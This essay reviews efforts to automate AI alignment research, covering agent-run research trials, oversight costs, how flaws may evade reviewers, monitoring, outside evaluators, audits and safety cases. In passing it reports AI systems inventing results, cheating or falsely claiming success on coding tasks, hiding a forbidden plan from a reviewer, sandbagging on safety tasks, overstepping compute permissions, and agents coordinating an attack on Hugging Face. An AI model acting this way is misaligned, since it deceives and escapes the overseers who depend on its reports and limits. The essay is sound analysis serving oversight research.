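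The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed processors and wrote up their papers with almost no help. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents struggled when those ideas failed. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, then spent more than four days refining a negative result. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

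Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, through poor judgement rather than dishonesty, and the lead agent caught the error each time.

Both attempts failed, but with only two attempts the true success rate could be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence), so the reasons for rejection are more informative than the count. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A software bug erased the agents' working context 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this.

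The team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to settle the question. The team reports similar failures for this run but no grade from the paper's authors.

### The price of an open-ended paper

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised Nguyen's main objection to the detector paper, that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that nothing would work.

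The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Part of the problem was that the AI reviews mixed fatal flaws with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Another AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

An AI reviewer that reliably recognised bad research would save labs a lot of expert time. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers in their test deserved rejection, so the test cannot distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything.

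The agents' model calls cost roughly $1,000 to $1,250 per paper. Suppose an attempt costs $1,200, leaving out processors, and an expert paid $150 an hour takes two eight-hour days to judge it. If one paper in ten were good enough, the cost per accepted paper would be

($1,200 + $2,400) / 0.1 = $36,000

Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes 1,000 hours of human time, which would cost about $150,000 at the same rate. On these assumptions, agents would be cheaper even if they succeeded only once in 41 attempts.

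The $2,400 figure for review is doubtful. The experts in this study could judge the papers in detail because they had already spent months on the same questions. A lab that wants research on a new question has no such reviewers unless it first pays people to do much of the research. Reviewers who knew less would take longer or miss more. At a success rate of one in ten, if reviewers accepted every good paper and one in nine bad papers, half of the accepted papers would be bad.

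### Ten weeks with one agent

Longer projects need supervision during the work as well as a review at the end. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a ten-week project in which one agent designed an image-recognition model. This task did have a score, the model's accuracy on test images, but people still had to give direction and make repairs.

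The agent changed one thing at a time, kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise discarded it. It ran about 100 experiments on successively harder problems. Its best result was on a small benchmark, where accuracy rose from about 70% to 97%. The first change accounted for four-fifths of that gain. Later, out of 29 consecutive proposals, only six helped, each by very little.

The agent did not recognise that it had run out of useful changes of that kind. It recovered after the researchers gave it access to the literature and permission to rewrite more of the code. The share of its proposals that changed the code, rather than just the settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The researchers changed its instructions at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

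In the final phase, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on its current design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this caution to their own rules, which made the agent discard every change that didn't immediately help, so it couldn't accept a temporarily worse result to reach a better design. But the agent also avoided bold ideas for some time after one had failed, even when the rules allowed them. Like the agents in the shadow evaluations, it didn't act on the right criticism even though it had access to it.

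During active phases, a person spent one to two hours a day on what the researchers call passive oversight, mostly watching for breakdowns and fixing them. For example, the agent twice tried to train a model on a shared computer where training was forbidden. If the oversight continued every weekday for ten weeks, it took 50 to 100 hours and cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour. The 2,400 hours of processor time would cost $7,200 at $3 an hour.

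The agent was active for about 168 hours, or 10% of the ten weeks, and spent the rest waiting for processors or training runs. Each active hour therefore needed roughly 18 to 36 minutes of human attention. A person doing the same research would also have spent a lot of time waiting, so comparing the agent with a full-time salary would make it look better than it should. Safdar and Saadeldin do not claim that the arrangement is cheaper than a human researcher, and they had no human working on the same problem for comparison.

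### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

People who looked for flaws in these projects found them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that more capable agents could produce mistaken research that convinces experts. Their paper makes this argument without experiments of its own and sets aside deliberate sabotage.

Alignment is hard to measure because a developer cannot safely put a very capable model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers must use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much the results reveal about the very capable model.

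Scientists have often made such judgements badly. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence. Later experiments and theory corrected them. But a developer that wrongly decides a model is safe may discover the mistake only after the model has caused a catastrophe.

This is a strong reason for caution, though developers get some feedback from less serious failures. The attack on Hugging Face exposed weaknesses that OpenAI could then fix. Such lessons will help less if the next model can cause irreversible harm.

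Human researchers also make mistakes, so Bowkis and colleagues need to show that an agent's mistakes would be harder to find. Their main reason is optimisation pressure. If a lab trains agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones people don't notice.

For example, suppose 100 papers contain 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Training could then have quite different effects:

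| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| Training fixes 72 obvious flaws | 8 | 20 | 9 | 19 |
| Training fixes 36 obvious flaws and disguises 36 | 8 | 56 | 13 | 51 |

If training fixes the obvious flaws, reviewers miss fewer flaws than before, although they catch a smaller share of those that remain. If training instead teaches the agent to disguise half of them, reviewers miss about twice as many. Reviewers would see a similar improvement in both cases, because the number of flaws they catch falls from 74 to 9 or 13. Optimisation pressure can therefore make a clean review much less reassuring, though it doesn't necessarily make the research worse.

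There is some evidence that models will try to look successful when they are not. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. In Anthropic's August study, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer in eight cases, but the agents in the shadow evaluations openly reported negative results. None of these tests measured whether training on human approval makes the flaws in research papers subtler, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

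Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent testing a model could name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test to the model, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI reviewers reported nonexistent differences between datasets, which gives this concern some support.

Another worry is that a way to align superintelligent AI might depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow. Software can check a formal mathematical proof that nobody understands, but no comparable checker exists for a claim about what a model is trying to do. Nobody can test this concern properly yet, because current agents don't produce alignment research of that kind.

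The volume of agents' work makes all these problems worse, because people have less time for each result. Agents may also begin to design the measures that other agents optimise against, which would spread any flaw in a measure to every study that used it. Experiments already show that agents can easily raise the score on one benchmark without fixing the underlying problem, even when people chose the benchmark.

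### Adding up results that depend on each other

Even if every paper is sound on its own, a developer can combine the papers badly. Their errors may coincide because the papers share a method or theory, the agents that wrote them share training, or the human reviewers share biases. Experiments on simple judgements support the concern about shared training, finding that large panels of AI judges can be worth only two or three independent ones. Researchers have much less evidence about how errors coincide across whole research papers.

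In the earlier example, ten independent papers that each halved the odds of scheming would reduce a 50% risk to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one theory, and would provide no evidence if it were false, then

risk = (1 − f) × risk if the theory is true + f × risk if it is false

where f is the chance that the theory is false. If f is 10%, and the papers themselves don't change that chance, the risk is

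0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times the figure the developer would get by treating the papers as independent. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would still leave a risk of 5%. Agents could write those papers cheaply, but the developer would learn more from one good test of the theory.

The arithmetic shows that a developer could be badly overconfident, though a careful team might include the chance that its theory is false. The harder problem is that perhaps nobody knows which papers depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that dependencies can appear suddenly. For instance, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

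They suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed using Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a network accounts only for dependencies that someone thought to include. A developer could also ask an agent to choose a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

The problem can also build up over generations, because the plan uses each trusted agent to help assess its successor. If every assessment had an independent 3% chance of approving an agent that is scheming, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be

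1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

After such a mistake, the developer would be relying on an agent that might sabotage the next assessment. The calculation is illustrative because nobody knows the true error rate.

### Judging the process behind the research

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* appeared in 2025, before Bowkis and colleagues published their argument, but it contains several possible replies. He separates research according to how people can evaluate it:

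- **"Number-go-up" research** improves a clear measure, such as a model's accuracy on a test.
- **"Normal science"** requires people to interpret experiments, but new experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof can test their interpretation.
- **Conceptual research** leaves reviewers with little to do except think and argue, as in much of philosophy and forecasting about the distant future.

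Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research. A lot of alignment research is experimental, such as testing whether a model that learns to write insecure code also starts to misbehave in other ways. Researchers can run these experiments quickly and look inside the models, which gives them an advantage over biologists and neuroscientists. He is therefore more optimistic about automating experimental alignment research than conceptual research.

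The shadow evaluations were mostly normal science in this sense. They give some support to the claim that experts can judge such work, because both reviewers were confident and found specific faults. They also show that current agents may do a task poorly even when people can evaluate it. The study reported only one review per paper, so it cannot show how often experts would agree.

When the research itself is hard to judge, Carlsmith would also examine the process that produced it. He gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because Bob could hardly have invented so much consistent detail. A superintelligence could easily have invented it, so the same alibi would be weaker evidence coming from one. Similarly, a manager can check an employee's code less thoroughly if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding bugs.

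Researchers could get this kind of evidence about an AI by training it on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to grade. They could also study its internal activity for signs of deception. Carlsmith acknowledges that a scheming AI could defeat the first method by behaving well whenever people could check.

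Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem that arises even without scheming. Suppose a lab trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn their flaws. Success on tasks people can grade helps only if people understand how it carries over to tasks they can't grade.

### Using agents to improve the checks

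Carlsmith's most practical proposal is to use agents for research on evaluation. A team could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the AI's help. Another team could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helped people find them. Agents could run many such experiments, and the methods that worked could then help people judge conceptual research.

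This would be a good use of cheap AI labour, because the experiments have known answers. It would still leave some doubt about questions whose answers nobody knows. Labs would also have to get the improved checks working before they needed to rely on them.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that judging whether an automated researcher is safe is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues consider that step especially dangerous. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this judging to build an automated researcher as good as the best human experts. He doesn't assume that they can directly judge work far beyond that level. Even at the human level, he notes, experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

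Wen and colleagues report that checking their agents' ideas took far less time than devising them would have. This offers some support for this optimism, but they already had a score to show which ideas were worth reading. No comparable study has shown the same advantage for a safety assessment, where much of the work is deciding which results matter.

Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing the amount that people have to check, through what they call compactification. Agents would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new studies designed to capture what they had learned. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. More accurate predictions would give the new studies a higher score.

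Suppose agents had written 1,000 papers. If people spent 12 hours reviewing each one, the work would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.8 million. If agents condensed the papers into 20 studies, experts could spend two full days on each for $48,000 in total. They could also repeat some of the experiments, which would be impractical for all 1,000 papers.

Nobody has yet shown that this works. The proposed score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, not whether either is correct. If all 1,000 papers depended on a false theory, a perfect summary would repeat the mistake. The time saved would still be useful if it were enough for reviewers to find and question the theory.

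They also propose measuring the problem directly. One team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with AI help. The researchers would record which errors survived and which review methods caught the most. They could also compare ways of dividing the work between people and agents. Hidden errors may differ from natural ones, but the results would begin to replace guesses about how much reviewers miss with data.

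### Whether current models are ready

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who does alignment research, argues in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are not yet aligned well enough for an automated researcher to take over. The graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no data. He thinks models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the increasingly serious work people give them. Dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved, and both are serious faults in a researcher.

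Barak expects progress in alignment to come from repeated rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and multi-agent systems, rather than from one brilliant idea that an AI might supply. AI can help with these experiments, but he doubts that it will be a "magic bullet".

He is more hopeful about AI oversight. He argues that alignment has kept improving past the point where people could reliably supervise everything, partly because models can monitor other models. He thinks this works because models have not shown very significant scheming or collusion. He wrote that in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes it less safe to assume that models won't collude, though it doesn't show that AI monitors will collude with the agents they watch.

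Barak also warns that if models begin to scheme, researchers will find it hard even to measure their alignment, because the models already know a lot about their situation. He does not want people to wait for AI to solve the problem, since companies will meanwhile keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including research on making it more capable.

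## How alignment programmes divide work between people and AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have not handed whole safety projects to agents. They give agents some stages of a project and keep others for people, and the case for delegating differs from stage to stage:

| Stage | Who does it now | For delegating | Against delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | In one early test, AI sometimes predicted better than experts which of two ideas would work | A poor choice wastes all the later work |
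| Designing the measure | People, with AI help | Agents can draft many test questions quickly | OpenAI's agents build training and test environments alone only 29% of the time, and a flawed measure spoils every result that relies on it |
| Proposing methods | Agents where a score exists, otherwise mostly people | Agents can try about 150 methods in two days | Without a score, agents settle on an idea too early |
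| Coding and running experiments | Mostly agents, with people stepping in | Agents work day and night and repair most crashes | OpenAI's agents launch training runs alone only 35% of the time |
| Interpreting results | People, often from an agent's draft | Agents can compare hundreds of runs | One agent concluded from six failed attempts that nothing could work |
| Checking for errors and cheating | AI first, then people for whatever it flags | People cannot read all the records | A checker may share the agent's blind spots, and people rarely see what it passes |
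| Deciding whether a model is safe | People | AI can gather and condense the evidence | Many results may depend on one false assumption, and a mistake could be catastrophic |

People mostly keep the stages where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. This fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Researchers usually think of proposing methods as the creative part of their job. Surprisingly, on problems with a good measure of success, agents did about equally well whether they started from a human idea or their own, so people can probably contribute more before and after the search for methods than during it.

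The stages still done by people limit how fast the whole project can move, however fast the agents become. A programme therefore has to decide which human work to expand as well as which work to hand over to AI.

### Cotton-Barratt's three types of work

Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, argues that plans to "automate alignment" mix three types of work:

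- **Empirical research** is designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. For example, an agent could test which training method most reduces flattery on a given benchmark.
- **Conceptual research** is working out what to aim for and how to measure it, such as deciding what should count as deception.
- **Direct alignment work** is making a particular model more aligned, for instance by checking its training data for tasks that reward cheating.

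He wants people to track the three separately because they need different abilities, and because an AI with subtly wrong goals could do different amounts of damage in each. Another team can repeat an experiment that an agent has biased, but an agent that biases the training of the next model may affect everything that model later does.

Empirical research will probably be the easiest of the three to automate. But it needs nearly the same abilities as ordinary AI research, which labs already have strong reasons to automate, so Cotton-Barratt does not consider speeding up its automation a priority. He would rather put effort into making automated experiments more useful, above all by choosing better what to measure.

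Suppose 1,000 experiments improve a benchmark, but only 10% of the improvement carries over to how models behave in real use. Doubling the number of experiments could at most double the real improvement, and would probably do less, since the easiest gains come first. With a better measure, for which 50% of the improvement carried over, the original experiments would produce five times the benefit. Once agents can run the experiments, the lab can easily run more of them, but developing a better measure still takes scarce expert judgement.

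Conceptual research could supply such measures, but it is harder to automate because it has no verifiable sign of progress. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting good examples to train models on, building software that gets better research out of existing models, and writing benchmarks for conceptual work. He thinks this would probably be good overall, although it could help people develop dangerous technologies. Grading the benchmarks would still require someone who can recognise good conceptual work.

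Labs already automate much direct alignment work, but Cotton-Barratt imagines going much further, with an AI that reflects on each change to itself instead of absorbing whatever its training rewards. If the AI already cared enough about being aligned and was honest with itself, its changes might make it more aligned over time. He admits that it would be hard to know whether the AI met those conditions at the start. People would also be giving the AI a say in what its own values became, as well as handing over labour.

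### Benchmarks for safety research

A proposal from the same month, the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), disagrees, at least in emphasis, about leaving empirical research to the labs. It argues that AI companies improve their agents at capabilities research by giving them more and more tasks with an easily verified score, and that researchers need to build such tasks for safety too if agents are to improve at safety research just as quickly.

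Benchmarks such as AuditBench already test AI models on particular safety research skills, at least two small companies specialise in safety research tasks, and labs measure these abilities internally. frmsaul wants one large, popular benchmark that would cover many skills, such as finding a hidden fault in a model or making a model harder to jailbreak. Researchers could use it to decide which tasks to delegate and to which model. It would also give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a public ranking to compete over, which might lead them to spend more on safety tasks.

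How much this would achieve depends on how well skill at capabilities research carries over to safety research. If it carries over almost completely, agents will improve at safety research anyway, and Cotton-Barratt is right to put the effort elsewhere. If it doesn't, training on safety tasks could make a large difference. A benchmark would help settle the question by showing whether models that score equally on capabilities research also score equally on safety research.

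According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently revealed that GPT-6 Astra had been sandbagging on safety research tasks, or deliberately doing worse than it could. A benchmark could help detect this, but only if researchers had reason to expect a higher score. For instance, they might notice that a model can debug a training program but can't fix an equally hard bug in a lie detector. If the model held back on both tasks, it would look less capable than it is.

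frmsaul does not claim that such a benchmark would automate the whole field. People would still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why, and some questions resist scoring, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The hope is that agents would free researchers to study how AI could cause harm, design new measures and make sense of surprising results. But that time could easily go into maintaining the benchmark, since Chen and colleagues had to keep replacing tests that models had outgrown.

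frmsaul acknowledges that safety benchmarks can also help capabilities research, but expects this effect to be small compared with the benefit, because companies already spend so much on capabilities.

### Senior judgement and junior jobs

If agents take over most of the coding, a safety programme may need different staff. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts research tasks into four categories, from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

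- **Specified execution**, such as running a known test on a new model.
- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for flattery.
- **Formalisation**, which means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to answer.
- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding what the field should work on.

To formalise "deceptive alignment", for example, researchers would have to define it so exactly that they could write a test for it and be confident that the test measured the right thing. Africa thinks most research agendas get stuck at this step. In three of the five he considered, the researchers said explicitly that they had not yet found the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 possible definitions, which he guessed might double a researcher's pace, but he did not expect that within 18 months it would be able to judge which one captured the real worry.

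He therefore recommends that funders stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in senior researchers with good judgement and in tools that let them direct many agents. As coding gets cheaper, choosing a good direction becomes more valuable because more work follows from it.

This advice is sensible, but its timing is doubtful. In March 2026 Africa expected the execution of clearly specified tasks to be almost fully automated within six to twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Some of those tasks were less clearly specified than the ones he had in mind, and his twelve months were not over, but a team that had stopped hiring engineers in March would probably have been short of them. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sees a key shortage of smart people who can carry out research. Africa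 calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and has low confidence in some of his own hiring advice.

Automating research could also leave fewer people with the experience to become senior researchers. People usually learn research judgement by running experiments, seeing most of them fail and working out why. If agents do that work, junior researchers may lose their jobs and their training.

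A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of senior researchers. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, of whom 10% leave each year. Juniors need five years of experience to replace them, and one junior in four eventually does. The field must then hire 40 juniors a year to stay the same size. If it hires only 20, the number of senior researchers stays at 100 for five years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. Five years later it has fallen to about 80, and it continues towards 50. Once anyone notices the shortage, training replacements takes another five years.

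The shortage won't matter much if AI acquires good research judgement within a few years. Otherwise, the field will have too few people able to check the agents just when the agents are producing the most work. Keeping some junior jobs is a fairly inexpensive way to guard against this.

Those jobs could change without disappearing. Juniors could repeat a sample of the agents' experiments from scratch, or search papers for errors that colleagues had planted. The lab could then estimate how many errors its reviews miss, and juniors would get prompt feedback on their judgement. Nobody knows whether they would learn as much from checking an agent's experiments as from struggling with their own.

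### Reserving computing power for safety

A research programme also needs computing power, and several proposals would reserve a share of it for safety. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% is the best-known example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman reaffirmed the figure in 2024 after Leike had said the company was not keeping its commitment. By then OpenAI was promising at least 20% of its computing resources for "safety measures", a broader category than the superintelligence research it had first announced.

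How much alignment research a safety quota requires depends heavily on whether monitoring counts as safety. If a lab spent all its computing power on agents and their monitors, and monitoring added 20% to the agents' cost, as it does at OpenAI, the monitors would use 20/120, or about 17%, of the total. A lab that counted monitoring as safety could fill five-sixths of a 20% quota without doing any alignment research.

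A quota on agents' time has a different weakness. Suppose a lab reserves 20% of its agents for safety, but an agent gets only half as much useful work done there as in capabilities research. Safety then receives

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

of the useful work. To bring this up to 20%, the lab would have to reserve a third of its agents. Even that would help only if enough experts were free to direct them and review their results, so a programme should probably reserve expert time as well.

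A company can give safety work priority instead of reserving a fixed share for it. When OpenAI tightened security in August 2026, many projects had to wait for a place in the new protected environments, and the company said it was prioritising safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This helps when processors are scarce, but the company can easily drop the priority.

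The public figures are too incomplete to show whether any lab meets a target of this kind. Anthropic's figures, 6% of research computing and 12% of AI-driven research, cover only one week. OpenAI's 77% rise in safety workweeks doesn't show what share of its staff works on safety. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number. Regular counts of people, processors and agent hours, using the same definition of safety each time, would be much more informative.

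### Outside evaluators

Such numbers would still come from the companies. In his essay, Amodei proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

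He also gives a good reason for it. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Longer reports do not solve this problem, even if AI can write them cheaply.

Outsiders can help find weaknesses in a lab's oversight, as METR and Redwood Research did in a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. Each organisation sent only one researcher, for three weeks in July and August 2026, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full findings, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

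In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

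Apollo's terms are the most detailed. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

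These protections are useful and seem stronger than those in the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. But the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can freely discuss substantive matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

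OpenAI replies that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its caution is reasonable, because an evaluator who visits several labs could carry secrets between them. The first published reports will show how much the restrictions matter.

Outside evaluators probably need permission and qualified staff more than a large budget. Six people working 40 hours a week for four months put in about 4,100 hours, which would cost around $610,000 at $150 an hour. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack about two-thirds as much, $400,000 in AI credits, for six days' work.

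### Audits required by law

Companies can withdraw voluntary access, so some governments want to require checks. Illinois was the first American state to require them, through a law called SB 315. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The audit covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the law's rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports. California and New York have frontier AI laws but do not require independent audits.

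SB 315 could apply to automated research. The bill requires a developer's published safety framework to address risks from the internal use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and agents that do research inside a lab are a clear example of such use.

An auditor can check whether a company kept the promises in its framework, such as having AI monitor all agents and people investigate every serious alert. It is harder to judge whether the monitors are good enough to make the model safe, which is a technical question, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Annual audits are also slow for this field. At OpenAI, agent time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and November 2026, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

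### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much earlier check, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

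A safety case for training is even harder to make because the model is not finished yet. Developers must base their argument on earlier versions of the model, or on the sandbox and monitors that would contain it if training went wrong.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a plan in which agents find and repair faulty training environments, while people also review the data. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

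The dissenting report is the best part of this design, because a reviewer whose job is to find the flaw has less reason to accept a persuasive argument and could use agents to search for evidence against it. The vetoes may protect less than they seem to, since the people who hold them work for the same company and face the same release schedule.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company also wants auditors to have enough access to verify the arguments in its safety cases. Until they do, OpenAI will write, challenge and judge those arguments itself.

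### Why cheap internal checks are not independent

Cheaper AI checking lets a lab inspect more of its work, but the lab still decides what the checker sees, what counts as a problem, how to respond to warnings and what to tell the public. Using another company's model might reduce shared errors, but the lab would still make all these decisions.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes two employees who emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. An AI reviewer with the same concern would have reported to the same executives.

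Suppose a lab's monitors detect 60% of dangerous projects and its managers stop half of those detected, so the lab stops 30% overall. Better monitors that detect 90% would raise this to 45%. With the old monitors and an outside body that made managers act on 90% of warnings, the lab would stop 54%. With both changes, it would stop 81%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a lab can spend heavily on detection and still gain less than it would from an outside body that can make managers act on warnings.

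Human staff are not independent of their employer either, because a company can end the access of anyone it employs to check its work. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers believe their safety advocacy was the real reason, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right.

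Outside evaluators depend on the company for access too, unless a law guarantees it, and they may depend on its technology. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, were free to criticise OpenAI's managers, but they relied on OpenAI's model to read most of the record, so they could have missed anything it failed to detect.
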